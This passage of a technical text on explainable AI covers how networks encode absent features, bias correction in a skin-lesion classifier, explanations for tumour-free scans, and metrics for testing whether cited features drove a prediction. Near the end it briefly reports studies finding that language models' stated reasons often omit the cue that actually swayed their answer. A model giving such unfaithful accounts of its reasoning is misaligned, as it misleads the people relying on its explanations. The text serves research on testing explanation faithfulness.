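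### Two ways to find one

If the missing concept never appears in images of the class, we can look for it in images of other classes. Hesse and colleagues do this with non-target attribution, in which they compute attributions for the class they want to explain on an image from another class. To explain "Irish setter", they ask which parts of a spaniel photograph raise or lower the "Irish setter" score. A strongly negative attribution on the spaniel's snout suggests that the network uses the absence of such a snout as evidence for a setter. In the green-pixel network, if an image has a green pixel, the attributions for "no green pixel" are negative at exactly that pixel.

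We can do the same with the message filter. With an all-zero baseline, the missing name received an attribution of 0 in the flagged message. If we keep the same baseline and weights but compute attributions for "phishing" on a legitimate message that includes a name, the name receives −1.8.

This result describes the model, though, and not any single decision. The flagged message still counts as phishing with a name in it.

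The second procedure reverses feature visualisation and searches for inputs that minimise a unit's activation. The search has to use the value before ReLU, because ReLU outputs zero for both a strongly suppressed unit and an idle one. It can optimise an image from scratch, but in experiments with photographs, Hesse and colleagues slid a window over existing images and kept the patches with the lowest activations. A person then has to look at these patches and decide what they have in common.

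Each procedure makes up for a weakness in the other. Attributions are noisy, so a negative one does not guarantee an encoded absence. Explaining every class on images from every other class also takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore find the patches that activate a unit least and compute attributions only on the photographs those patches came from. On a network with 1,000 classes, the average negative attribution was 178 on these photographs and 112 on random ones. The search helped, but the average on random photographs was high enough that a negative region in one heat map is weak evidence by itself.

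Minimisation assumes that a low value means suppression. But in networks whose activation functions treat positive and negative values alike, a unit may signal a concept's presence with a negative value. The most and least activating patches would then swap meanings.

### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested whether large networks encode absences, using several networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel in a network's final layer before the classification, they chose the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The table gives the averages for two of the networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50.

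| Patch pasted into the image | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Any patch hides part of the photograph and adds hard edges that the network rarely saw in training. Either could lower the activation, whatever the patch shows. The random patches control for this because they cover the same area and have comparable edges, and they lower the activation by about a tenth in both networks. The least-activating patches lower it by 68 per cent in VGG19 and 83 per cent in ResNet-50, so most of that drop must come from what the patches contain.

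The researchers also tested patches from an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which describes units with logical expressions that can include "not". The method may label a unit "not X" because the unit tends to be active where X is absent. In VGG19, the channels with such a label averaged 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch showing X. A concept can be absent where a unit is active without its presence suppressing the unit, so such a label is not evidence that the network uses the absence.

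The researchers report that least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, on 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and on 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer, a network with a different design. They conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. However, the test is easy to pass, because a channel counts if a search through a large collection of photographs finds patches that lower its activation more than random ones do. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the activation is an average over the whole image, so a patch chosen for its low value will tend to lower the average wherever it is placed. The count shows that suppression is common, but gives little indication of how much it matters to the classification.

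To address that question, they ran another experiment on photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. For each photograph, they found the channel that mattered most to the decision and pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least along the photograph's border. The predicted class changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch that shows a German shepherd can add evidence for "German shepherd" as well as suppress "Border collie". When the researchers allowed only suppression, by ensuring that no unit's activation rose, the class changed in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches.

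Only the second comparison concerns absences, and its effect is real but small. Hesse and colleagues consider it a conservative estimate because they chose patches for only one channel per image. Even so, the 84 per cent figure should not be quoted as the effect of missing features.

The examples suggest that the networks use the absence of features found in closely related classes. One ResNet-50 channel that matters for recognising Border collies responds most to parts of Border collies and least to parts of Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. This fits Dhurandhar and colleagues' argument that absences help most when two classes are similar. However, there are only a handful of examples, and for each channel the researchers chose to show three similar patches out of eight. The full sets show that some channels encode the absence of several different things, which a short explanation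 would have to list or leave out.

### A skin-lesion classifier that relied on a missing patch

A classifier can also rely on an absence that it should not use. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, images of benign lesions often contain colourful patches lying on the skin. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", even though the patch has nothing to do with the lesion.

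Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias. They added an artificial patch to every benign image in a training set of 1,168 photographs and to none of the malignant ones. They then trained networks in three ways. The first received no correction. The second used an existing remedy, which penalises the network during training whenever the patch receives a large attribution for the correct class. Since only benign images had patches, this discouraged the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign". The third added a penalty for the other class:

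Loss = classification error + λ × (attribution of the patch for "benign" + attribution of the patch for "malignant")

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which uses the absolute values of the attributions. The second attribution, a non-target attribution, measures how much a patch in a benign image lowers the "malignant" score, and so how much the network treats the patch's absence as a sign of cancer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers doubled the weight of the single penalty in the second version.

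The table shows the proportion of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Malignant, with patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, no patch | Average with no patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Presence penalised | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence penalised | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

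Without a correction, the network classified almost entirely by the patch. With the existing remedy, adding a patch to malignant images still cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.17, even though the remedy looks successful in the last column. The network had largely stopped treating the patch as evidence for "benign", but it still treated the patch's absence as evidence for "malignant". Penalising the use of both kinds of evidence raised accuracy on malignant images with a patch to 0.43 and average accuracy on images without patches from 0.77 to 0.81.

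A network trained on data without the bias also averaged 0.81, and Hesse and colleagues conclude from this that their method removes the bias. The first column doesn't support so strong a claim. Even with both penalties, a patch cuts accuracy on malignant images by more than half, and the network classifies 57 per cent of them as benign, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that the training set contained no malignant images with a patch, so neither penalty ever applied to them.

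The improvement on malignant images with a patch is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.05. The gain from 0.77 to 0.81 is less certain because the higher figure had a standard deviation of 0.03. When only half of the benign training images had a patch, both corrected networks averaged 0.83 on images without patches, and the second penalty helped only when the bias was reversed in the test images. The second penalty also roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

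An auditor who checks heat maps only on test images with the same bias as the training data could miss the difference between the two corrected networks. On those images, the patch received 40 per cent of the attribution in the uncorrected network, 8 per cent with presence penalised and 7 per cent with both penalties. Yet one corrected network recognised 17 per cent of the malignant images with a patch and the other 43 per cent. To see this difference, an auditor would have to compute attributions for "malignant" on benign images, or add a patch to a malignant image and rerun the network.

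### Explaining a scan with no tumour

In medicine, the classification is often that something is absent. A heat map can at least show where a network found a tumour, but when the network finds none, there is no location to show, and a map that highlights healthy tissue is more likely to puzzle the reader than help. A doctor could describe what a tumour would have looked like and say that the scan doesn't show it.

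In *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) propose a definition and an algorithm for explaining why a model classifies a scan as tumour-free. Their tool, nito, does most of its computation before it receives a patient's scan, using the model and a data set to compute an explanation template. When the model classifies a new scan as tumour-free, nito projects the template onto that scan. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are secret. They tried nito on several medical data sets of solid tumours, and discuss where the implementation departs from the theory.

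The theory is actual causality, which defines what it means for one particular event to cause another. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, had already worked out what it requires of an explanation for "no tumour". The explanation must be a minimal set of pixels, with their values, that meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which means that the model must output "no tumour" with high probability when we give these pixels the same values in other scans. The second is a form of necessity. In most scans that have these pixel values and a "no tumour" result, at least one of the pixels must belong to a minimal group of pixels whose values could be changed to make the model output "tumour".

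Both conditions are too easy to meet because tumours are rare. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a tumour. If we fix a single pixel anywhere in the brain, the model will answer "no tumour" for about 999 scans in 1,000, so that pixel is sufficient with a probability of 99.9 per cent. It probably also belongs to some group of pixels that could be changed to look like a tumour. An arbitrary pixel would then meet both conditions and count as an explanation.

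Chockler and Halpern make two changes. They calculate the probabilities only over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and they require both probabilities to be very close to 1. If 30 per cent of these patients have a tumour, the single pixel is sufficient in only about 70 per cent of scans, so it does not qualify as an explanation. A valid explanation has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there very unlikely. As with Shapley values, what counts as a good explanation depends on the reference data.

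Finding a set of pixels sufficient for the classification "no tumour" is harder than finding one for "tumour". The usual tools rank pixels by importance and add them to the explanation in that order until the set is sufficient. But a tumour could appear in any part of the brain, so all the pixels in a tumour-free scan are about equally important, and the ranking doesn't help choose which to add first.

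We can avoid this problem if we know from medicine how small a tumour can be. We can then spread a "net" of pixels over the scan, with gaps too small for a tumour to fit through, and explain the result by saying that none of these pixels can be part of one. If the smallest tumour is round and 20 pixels wide, the lines of a square grid can be at most 14 pixels apart, because the diagonal gap between points must also be smaller than the tumour. A scan of 256 by 256 pixels would then need roughly 330 of its 65,536 pixels.

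The grid of 330 dots covers the whole scan, which is necessary to support a claim that there is no tumour anywhere. However, it relies on an assumption about tumour size, and it wouldn't suit a disease that spreads thinly through the tissue without forming a solid mass. It also looks nothing like the reasons a doctor would give. Chockler and Halpern describe a radiologist who points to the most suspicious regions and explains why each is not a tumour. Their definition can produce something similar if we lower the required probability of sufficiency or consider only the suspicious regions. The explanation is then shorter and easier to check, but it leaves the rest of the scan unexplained.

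A template computed in advance saves time when a result comes in, which helps in a busy clinic. But if the data set it was computed from has no examples of some kind of tumour, the template is unlikely to rule that kind out. An explanation of the model's answer also doesn't show whether the answer is right. When a model misses a tumour, a faithful explanation reflects why the model missed it, and it may look much like the explanation of a healthy scan.

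A year later, the three researchers behind nito and two new colleagues took a different approach in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026). They write that explanations made by masking parts of an image are "less insightful" for negative results. Their method instead edits the scan until the classifier reports a tumour, which shows the reader what would have produced a positive result.

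The method first builds a library of scans that the classifier labels as showing a tumour, and for each one finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. To explain a tumour-free result, it finds the most similar scan in the library and takes the pixel values from its minimal set. It then gradually shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the new scan towards those values, running the classifier after every step. If the classification doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. Unlike Luss and colleagues' method for faces, it doesn't use an image generator, so the edit can't reflect a generator's biases. It can darken pixels as well as brighten them, so the result is a counterfactual in the broad sense and not strictly a pertinent negative.

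The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. The better of two versions changed the classification of 85 per cent of the brain scans and 67 per cent of the skin images under a strict limit on how far the edited image could differ from the original. That limit differed between the two sets, so the rates aren't comparable. Rival methods that use image generators changed the classification of more skin images when the limit was looser, but they did so by altering large parts of the picture.

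The classifier missed a tumour in one of the scans, but a small edit was enough to make it report one. The edit shows a doctor how close the classifier was to the other answer, though only someone who already knows about the tumour can tell that the original answer was wrong.

Each edited scan also shows only one place where a tumour could have been. By default the method takes the position from the similar scan in the library, but a doctor worried about one region can choose the position instead, to find out what would have had to appear there to change the classification. Explaining why the whole scan was classified as clear would take many such edits, or something like the net.

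If changing a few odd pixels is enough to change the classifier's result, the method will return those pixels, even if they don't look like a tumour to a doctor. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it exposes a flaw in the classifier. That seems right for an engineer checking the model, but a patient or doctor who reads the edited scan as a picture of the disease would be misled. The researchers have not yet studied whether clinicians find the images useful.

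## Testing whether the cited features moved the model

Editing a scan until the classifier reports a tumour also tests the explanation, because the classifier gives a different answer on the edited scan. A sentence such as "flagged because it asks for your password and does not use your name" does not include such a test, but we can test it by changing the features it cites and running the classifier again. Covert and colleagues trace this reasoning to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause.

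To test an explanation, we turn it into a claim that could be false, choose a change to the input, run the model on the changed input, and compare the result with that of a control, a similar change that should make no difference.

### What the explanation claims

"Flagged because it asks for your password" could mean that the request contributed to the verdict, in which case removing it lowers the phishing score. It could also mean that the request was enough for the verdict, so the message still counts as phishing after we remove every other present feature. Or it could mean that the request was decisive, so removing it alone changes the verdict. To run these tests for an absent feature, we add features instead of removing them.

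The next table runs these tests on the message that scored 2.5. "Keep only this" means removing all the other present features.

| Cited reason | Score when we change only this | Score when we keep only this |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Link does not match the sender | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| No name and unknown sender | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Asks for a password and has no name | −1.3 | 1.0 |

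A reason contributed if its score in the middle column is below 2.5, and it was decisive if that score is zero or less. It was enough if its score in the last column is above zero. The password request contributed and was enough, but it was not decisive. The two absences together were decisive but not enough, since the filter passes a message that has none of the four features. Together, the password request and the missing name pass all three tests.

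A reason that fails one test may pass another, so a tester who picks the test after seeing the results can make most explanations look good. To prevent this, testers need to state what an explanation claims before they test it.

If the explanation gives each feature a number, the numbers are a claim too. A measure called infidelity changes some features, compares the fall in score that the attributions predict with the actual fall, and averages the squared error:

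Infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

With an all-zero baseline, the attributions for the password request and the link were 2.0 and 1.5, exactly how much the score falls when we remove each one, so the infidelity is zero. The Shapley values based on average messages were 1.90 and 1.35, and their infidelity is about 0.016. The test removes features instead of comparing them with an average message, so some of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from the mismatch between the two baselines.

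### Removing present features

Two scores are common for explanations that simply list features. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both for text in 2020, and Shanklin and colleagues write them as

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here s is the model's score for the class it predicted, x is the input and R is the set of cited features. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the cited features. Low sufficiency is better, because it means that the score drops little when only those features remain. Citing the password request alone gives a comprehensiveness of 2.0 and a sufficiency of 1.5. Citing both the request and the link gives 3.5 and 0.

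An explanation that cites every present feature gets those last values, which are the best possible for this message. Scores are therefore comparable only between lists of the same length. Averaging over several lengths is one way around this. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the top one to five words for short texts and the top 1 to 5 per cent for long ones.

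A deletion curve extends this idea to a full ranking. We remove the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on for L steps, and average the falls:

Deletion score = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], for k = 0 to L

If an explanation ranks the password request above the link, the score falls by 0, 2.0 and 3.5, an average of 1.83. The opposite ranking gives an average of 1.67. Many researchers, including Hsieh and colleagues, instead report the area under the curve of the remaining score, where lower is better, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

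The reverse procedure starts from a blank input and puts the top-ranked features back. Researchers call the result an insertion score, but we can call it a restoration score because the procedure only restores features that the original input had and doesn't test absent ones.

DeYoung and colleagues based their scores on the probability of the predicted class, which can hide a feature's contribution when the model is very confident. Suppose our filter converted its scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function. A message with a score of 10 would have a phishing probability of 0.99995. Removing a password request would lower the score to 8 but the probability only to 0.9997, which looks like no effect. The raw score is safer for testing whether a feature contributed.

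These numbers mean little without a control. The simplest control is to remove the same number of uncited features at random. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a stricter one, which changes the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features by the same amount and counts how often the top one moves the prediction more. It also compares models within a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but may use different features. If the explanations of two such models name different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. If this doesn't hold, the explanations may describe what generally goes with phishing rather than how either model makes its predictions.

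### Features that back each other up

Removing only the password request from our message leaves a score of 0.5, and removing only the link leaves 1.0. Neither removal changes the label, because either feature is enough to keep the score above zero. Removing both brings the score to −1.0, and the filter lets the message through. Someone who removes one feature at a time and looks only at the label will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

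The score falls here because the filter adds up its features. In other models, changing a feature can leave even the score unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model that applies one penalty if either of two factors is adverse, so replacing one of them changes nothing for an applicant when both are adverse.

The reverse problem occurs when a penalty applies only if two factors are adverse together. In another of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit jointly raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Replacing either factor in the pair removes the whole 4, so testing one factor at a time counts the same effect twice. Shapley values avoid the double counting by assigning 2 to each factor in the pair. A lender that used them to name its top two reasons would list missed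 payments and inquiries, although correcting the credit history or the credit use would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use was wrong, the lender's notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

This matters in practice because researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in rejection notices. Shanklin and colleagues don't think single-factor tests should replace Shapley values, since those tests fail in the either/or case. The method has to suit the notice's purpose, and a notice meant to help people correct errors needs to highlight factors whose correction would make a large difference.

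Testing every combination of features would solve the problem, but 20 features have more than a million combinations. A workable compromise is to change all the cited features at once. If the class changes, we restore them one at a time to see which changes were necessary. If the class stays the same, something the explanation left out was enough to maintain it. A test of sufficiency also helps, because it removes all the uncited features, including the backup.

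Suppose someone explains the same verdict by citing a spelling mistake in the message and a missing company logo. The filter gives these features no weight, though both sound like good reasons to suspect phishing. Correcting the spelling, adding a logo or doing both leaves the score at 2.5. The explanation is therefore false on all three readings of "because", since the features did not contribute to the verdict, were not enough to produce it and were not decisive.

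Testing each feature once is enough to show whether it affected a linear filter's score. A neural network's score might also stay the same when we remove the spelling mistake because other features make up for its absence. To rule that out, we repeat the test on a version of the message without the password request. Our filter scores that version 0.5 with or without the spelling mistake.

### Adding what the explanation cites as missing

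Removal tests can't check whether a feature's absence affected the classification, and for some classes they can't check any feature at all. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, point out that many models have a catch-all class for inputs that don't fit the others. An input in that class tends to stay there however much we remove from it. "Legitimate" is the catch-all class in our filter. A message with none of the four features scores −1.0 and has nothing to remove, so we can learn why it passed only by adding features. A password request would raise the score to 1.0 and a mismatched link would raise it to 0.5, so the absence of each was decisive.

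For a classifier that takes the text itself as input, the phrase we insert should add the missing feature and as little else as possible. "Dear Maria" adds a name and a polite opening. "Maria, thanks for your help on Tuesday" also suggests that the sender knows her, so a fall in the score would be weak evidence that the name mattered.

A missing feature should be added where the explanation implies it is missing. "It does not address you by name" is about the greeting, so the name should be added there. Adding "Maria" after the signature tests whether the model reacts to the name anywhere in the text, which is useful to know but is a different claim from the one in the explanation.

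The test needs several versions, because the model may react to a particular name or phrase. Combining five names with four greetings gives 20 versions, and we can report the average change in score and the share of versions that changed the class. If 12 of the 20 change it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is still wide, from about 39 to 78 per cent. The interval also assumes that the versions are a random sample of greetings, which handwritten ones rarely are. A single version that changes the class shows that a name can change it, but not that a name usually would. If a search program tried hundreds of versions to find that one, it is weak support for the explanation.

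The controls are additions of similar length in the same place that lack the cited feature, such as "Good morning" or "Dear customer". The quantity of interest is then

Effect of the name = average fall with a name − average fall with a control greeting

Suppose a neural filter gives the original message a score of 2.5, the versions with a name an average of 0.9, and the versions with a control greeting an average of 2.1. Adding a greeting with a name lowers the score by 1.6, but 0.4 of that comes from adding any greeting, and the name itself accounts for the other 1.2. Hesse and colleagues used random patches as the same kind of control when they pasted patches into photographs.

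With more than two classes, we should check the original class's score as well as the label. Adding a feature can change the label just by adding evidence for another class, as the pasted patch of a German shepherd could.

Insertion can also test the explanations a language model gives for its own answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) tests whether the model's explanation mentions an inserted word that changed its answer.

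### When the model reacts to the edit

The main objection to all these tests is that the edited inputs are unlike the training data. A message with its key sentence cut out may not read like a message, and few photographs contain black squares like those used to hide features. If the score falls, we can't tell whether it fell because the feature was gone or because the input was strange. This problem is especially serious for tests of sufficiency, which may leave a text classifier with only three words out of a hundred.

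Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods for ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They then repeated the ranking with other ways of removing pixels, such as adding noise, filling with one colour, or shuffling the pixels in a region. The ranking depended heavily on how the pixels were replaced, so anyone who wanted a particular method to rank first could look for a replacement that favoured it.

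They also proved that this happens even in linear models, whose workings are fully visible. Suppose a score is the brightness of one pixel plus three times the brightness of another, and their brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.2. Turning the first pixel black lowers the score by 0.9 and turning the second black lowers it by 0.6, so the first looks more important. But if we add the same amount of noise to each, the second pixel changes the score three times as much. This is because blacking out a pixel tests how much its current brightness contributed to the score, while adding noise tests how sensitive the model is to that pixel.

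Restoration scores ranked the methods much more consistently than deletion scores across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but that doesn't make them a good measure of faithfulness. The ranking is consistent because restoration starts from an image that is all replacement, so methods score well if they quickly bring back something the network can recognise. About 80 per cent of the restoration score came from images far from the training data, while about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

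An alternative to cutting a feature is to replace it with something more realistic. In text, this could mean rewriting a sentence that asks for a password so that it asks for something harmless. In images, Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed the most information also pushed the image furthest from the training data. This trade-off remained when a program filled the gap with plausible content. They propose using an artificial image that activates none of the features in the layer before the classification. It did better on the trade-off than existing replacements, but it has to be computed separately for every model.

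For tabular data, a simpler source of realistic values is other people's records. The official American guidance on credit notices gives two examples of how to choose reasons. One compares the applicant with the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the other with the average of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour the first, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and because this comparison shows the applicant what would have been good enough. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for such a reference point, but their example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Perhaps very few applicants do that well on all of them.

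Since no replacement is neutral, a tester can try several and report how much the results differ. If the score moves whether we delete a feature, rewrite it or swap it for a typical value, the change is probably not due to the strangeness of any one edit. If the results conflict, the explanation may still be right for one baseline, and its author should say which.

Retraining is a more expensive reply. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the top-ranked features from every input in the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure the loss of accuracy:

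Loss = accuracy with all features − accuracy after removal and retraining

The new model is trained on edited inputs throughout, so these inputs no longer differ from its training data. The control removes the same number of features at random. Oddly, many popular attribution methods did no better than this control.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to the test itself in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. A new model can learn from any information that remains, including features the original model ignored. Suppose that every phishing message in the training data has both a password request and a mismatched link, and that the original filter uses only the request. Removing the request from all messages and retraining the filter hardly affects accuracy, because the new filter uses the link. The explanation "it asks for a password" therefore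 fails the test, even though it was faithful to the original filter.

They also found that features with negative attributions can leak the class. For example, a shape might appear in pictures of both cats and dogs but be more typical of dogs. Removing the top evidence for each picture's class deletes the shape from the dog pictures, where it is evidence for "dog", but leaves it in the cat pictures, where it is evidence against "cat". The shape then occurs only with cats, and the new model can use it to recognise them.

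Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest, and retrain. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists earlier work that also trained models on only the cited features. Cai and colleagues compared removing the top-ranked features with keeping them, on three sets of small images, with 90 per cent of the features removed each time. When they removed the top-ranked features, all three attribution methods they tested did worse than random. When they kept those features, integrated gradients consistently did better than the other two methods. They also propose retraining only the last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time. This makes the test about 100 times faster and keeps most of the original model intact.

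Cai and colleagues count it in favour of their test that integrated gradients scores best, as expected from theory. This is partly circular, since the test is supposed to establish which methods are best. On Swin-T, a newer type of network, integrated gradients scored hardly better than random in the same test. They suggest reasons for this in the method itself, but they can't rule out a fault in the test without knowing how the network works. Retraining also compares attribution methods over a whole data set, so it can't show the recipient of one message whether the password request moved the filter that flagged it.

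When we remove a cited feature to test a single explanation, the model may react to the edit itself rather than to the loss of the feature. The easiest way to check is to use a matched control, such as cutting an uncited sentence of the same length or covering an uncited part of the image. If the model is reacting to the edit itself, it should react to the control too. Subtracting the control's effect leaves the part due to the cited feature, but this works only as well as the match. For example, cutting a request for a password may leave a message with no purpose, so cutting a remark about the weather, which leaves a normal message, may be a poor control.

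### How far the tests agree

Results for the same explanations often depend on the metric used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest on one metric was often ranked lowest on another. It recommends using several metrics and reporting where their results differ. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that score best on one measure of how many words must be removed before the decision changes may score worst on sufficiency.

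Noise and unrealistic inputs could account for some of this, but metrics can disagree without either. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four present features and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. They then compared three explanations of this score, each of which ranks all four features:

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
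|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The one in the first row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own but scores worst on the other two metrics. Feature 1 matters a lot when it can combine with features 3 and 4, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. All nine numbers are exact, so better measurement would not make the metrics agree. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric means choosing what the explanation claims, and that the choice must be justified by the setting in which people will use it.

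Even if all the metrics agreed, they could share a fault. To test them, we need explanations that we already know to be faithful or unfaithful. A measure called diagnosticity uses pairs of explanations, one more faithful than the other, and counts how often a metric gives the more faithful one a higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Earlier work used diagnosticity for attributions. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends it to explanations in ordinary language by editing models, so that researchers know which explanation fits the edited model.

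Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used decision trees, which reach each prediction through a visible series of yes/no questions. They trained one tree on images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each data set had 52,000 images, including 2,000 for testing. They built an explanation for each prediction from the pixels the tree had used, and scored these explanations with four metrics. They say a perfect explanation should score 1 on three of the metrics and 0 on the fourth, infidelity.

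| Metric | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 5.99 | about 86 million |

No metric gave the perfect explanations a perfect score. The study concludes that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use, and it attributes the worse results on textured backgrounds to unrealistic inputs. Blacking out part of an image changes little when the background is already black, but it leaves a visible hole in a textured background.

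The conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. A tree shows which pixels it used, but the researchers also had to assign each pixel an importance, which they based on how well it had separated the training data. That importance need not match what the metrics measure, which is how far the output moves when the pixel changes. Region perturbation is essentially a deletion score, an average fall in the output that need not equal 1 even for a perfect explanation. This score also did not get worse on textured backgrounds. The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss, because the researchers built the explanations the same way both times, though from different trees.

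Anyone planning to use a metric can first run a smaller version of this check on a model with visible weights. In our message filter, "it asks for a password and its link does not match" has a comprehensiveness of 3.5, and "it has a spelling mistake" has 0. Among the absent features, adding a name and a known sender lowers the score by 3.0, and adding a logo doesn't change it. A metric that can't distinguish the features that moved the score from those that didn't is no use on a neural network, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

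## When a language model states its own reasons

A language model can write its own explanation, whereas with a message filter or an image network, somebody has to compute which features to cite. If we ask a language model to classify an email and give reasons, it may answer that the email is phishing because the message asks for your password and does not address you by name. Such a self-explanation takes almost no effort to produce and requires no access to the model's internals. It can also cite a missing feature as easily as a present one, without a baseline or a list of candidates.

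However, nothing ensures that the stated reason influenced the classification. A language model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It may therefore cite the missing name because advice about phishing often warns of impersonal greetings, rather than because the name's absence affected its answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions and found that models' stated reasoning often left out the cue that had swayed the answer. Atanasova and colleagues tested explanations the same year by inserting words into the input. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues asked models to edit their own inputs and then classify the result. Several later studies use versions of that check.

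### Three ways to ask for reasons

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) compared three forms of self-explanation. The table shows them adapted to a phishing message.

| Form | Sample prompt | Text for the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "List the words in this message that mattered most to your classification." | The message with those words masked |
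| Redaction | "Copy this message, but put REDACTED in place of the words that mattered most to your classification." | The model's redacted copy |
| Counterfactual | "Change as few words as you can so that you would classify this message as legitimate." | The model's edited copy |

We check all three the same way. We open a new session, so that the model can't see its earlier answer, and ask it to classify the changed text with the original prompt. The explanation passes if the class changes. Doi and colleagues mask words instead of deleting them, so that the sentence stays grammatical. They also reject counterfactuals that contain the name of a class, since a model could otherwise pass by writing "this message is legitimate".

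A pass means the cited words were decisive, which is the strictest reading of "because". For our message filter, the true statement "it asks for your password" would fail because the mismatched link alone would keep the message flagged. A low pass rate shows that the stated reasons were not decisive, but not that the model made them up.

Word lists and redactions can only pick out words in the message, so they can't show that something is missing. A counterfactual can, because the model can add something to the message. An explanation written in ordinary prose can mention anything, but someone has to turn it into an edit before testing it, which is easy for "it asks for your password" and hard for "the tone feels wrong".

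### Checking a claimed absence

To test a model's claim that a missing feature affected its classification, we add the feature and run the model again. A suitable prompt would be "Name one thing missing from this message that made you more likely to call it phishing, and say where it would normally appear." If the answer is the recipient's name in the greeting, we add the name there, classify the message in a new session, and compare the result with the result for a control greeting such as "Dear customer".

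The tester should write the addition, because a model that we ask to supply the missing name may write a whole friendly sentence.

This test shows whether the name affects the verdict on one message, but not whether the model cites the missing name because it mattered or because people usually cite it. For that we also need messages where the model doesn't cite it. Suppose a model flags 200 messages, none of which uses the recipient's name, and cites the missing name for 100 of them. We add the name to all 200. If the verdict changes for 40 of the messages where the model cited the missing name and 40 of the others, the name affects the verdict, but the explanations don't help us predict when. If it changes for 60 and 10 instead, the explanations help us predict which verdicts depend on the name.

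Some texts state an absence outright. A doctor's notes may include the words "no leg swelling", whereas an email without a greeting has no words about greetings. Changing "no leg swelling" to "leg swelling" shows whether the finding affects the model's classification. Deleting the phrase shows whether the model treats unmentioned swelling as absent.

None of the four experimental studies described next was designed to test a model's claims that a feature is absent, so their scores don't measure how often such claims are true. The studies do show how far we can trust stated reasons in general.

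### When the explanation is a single word

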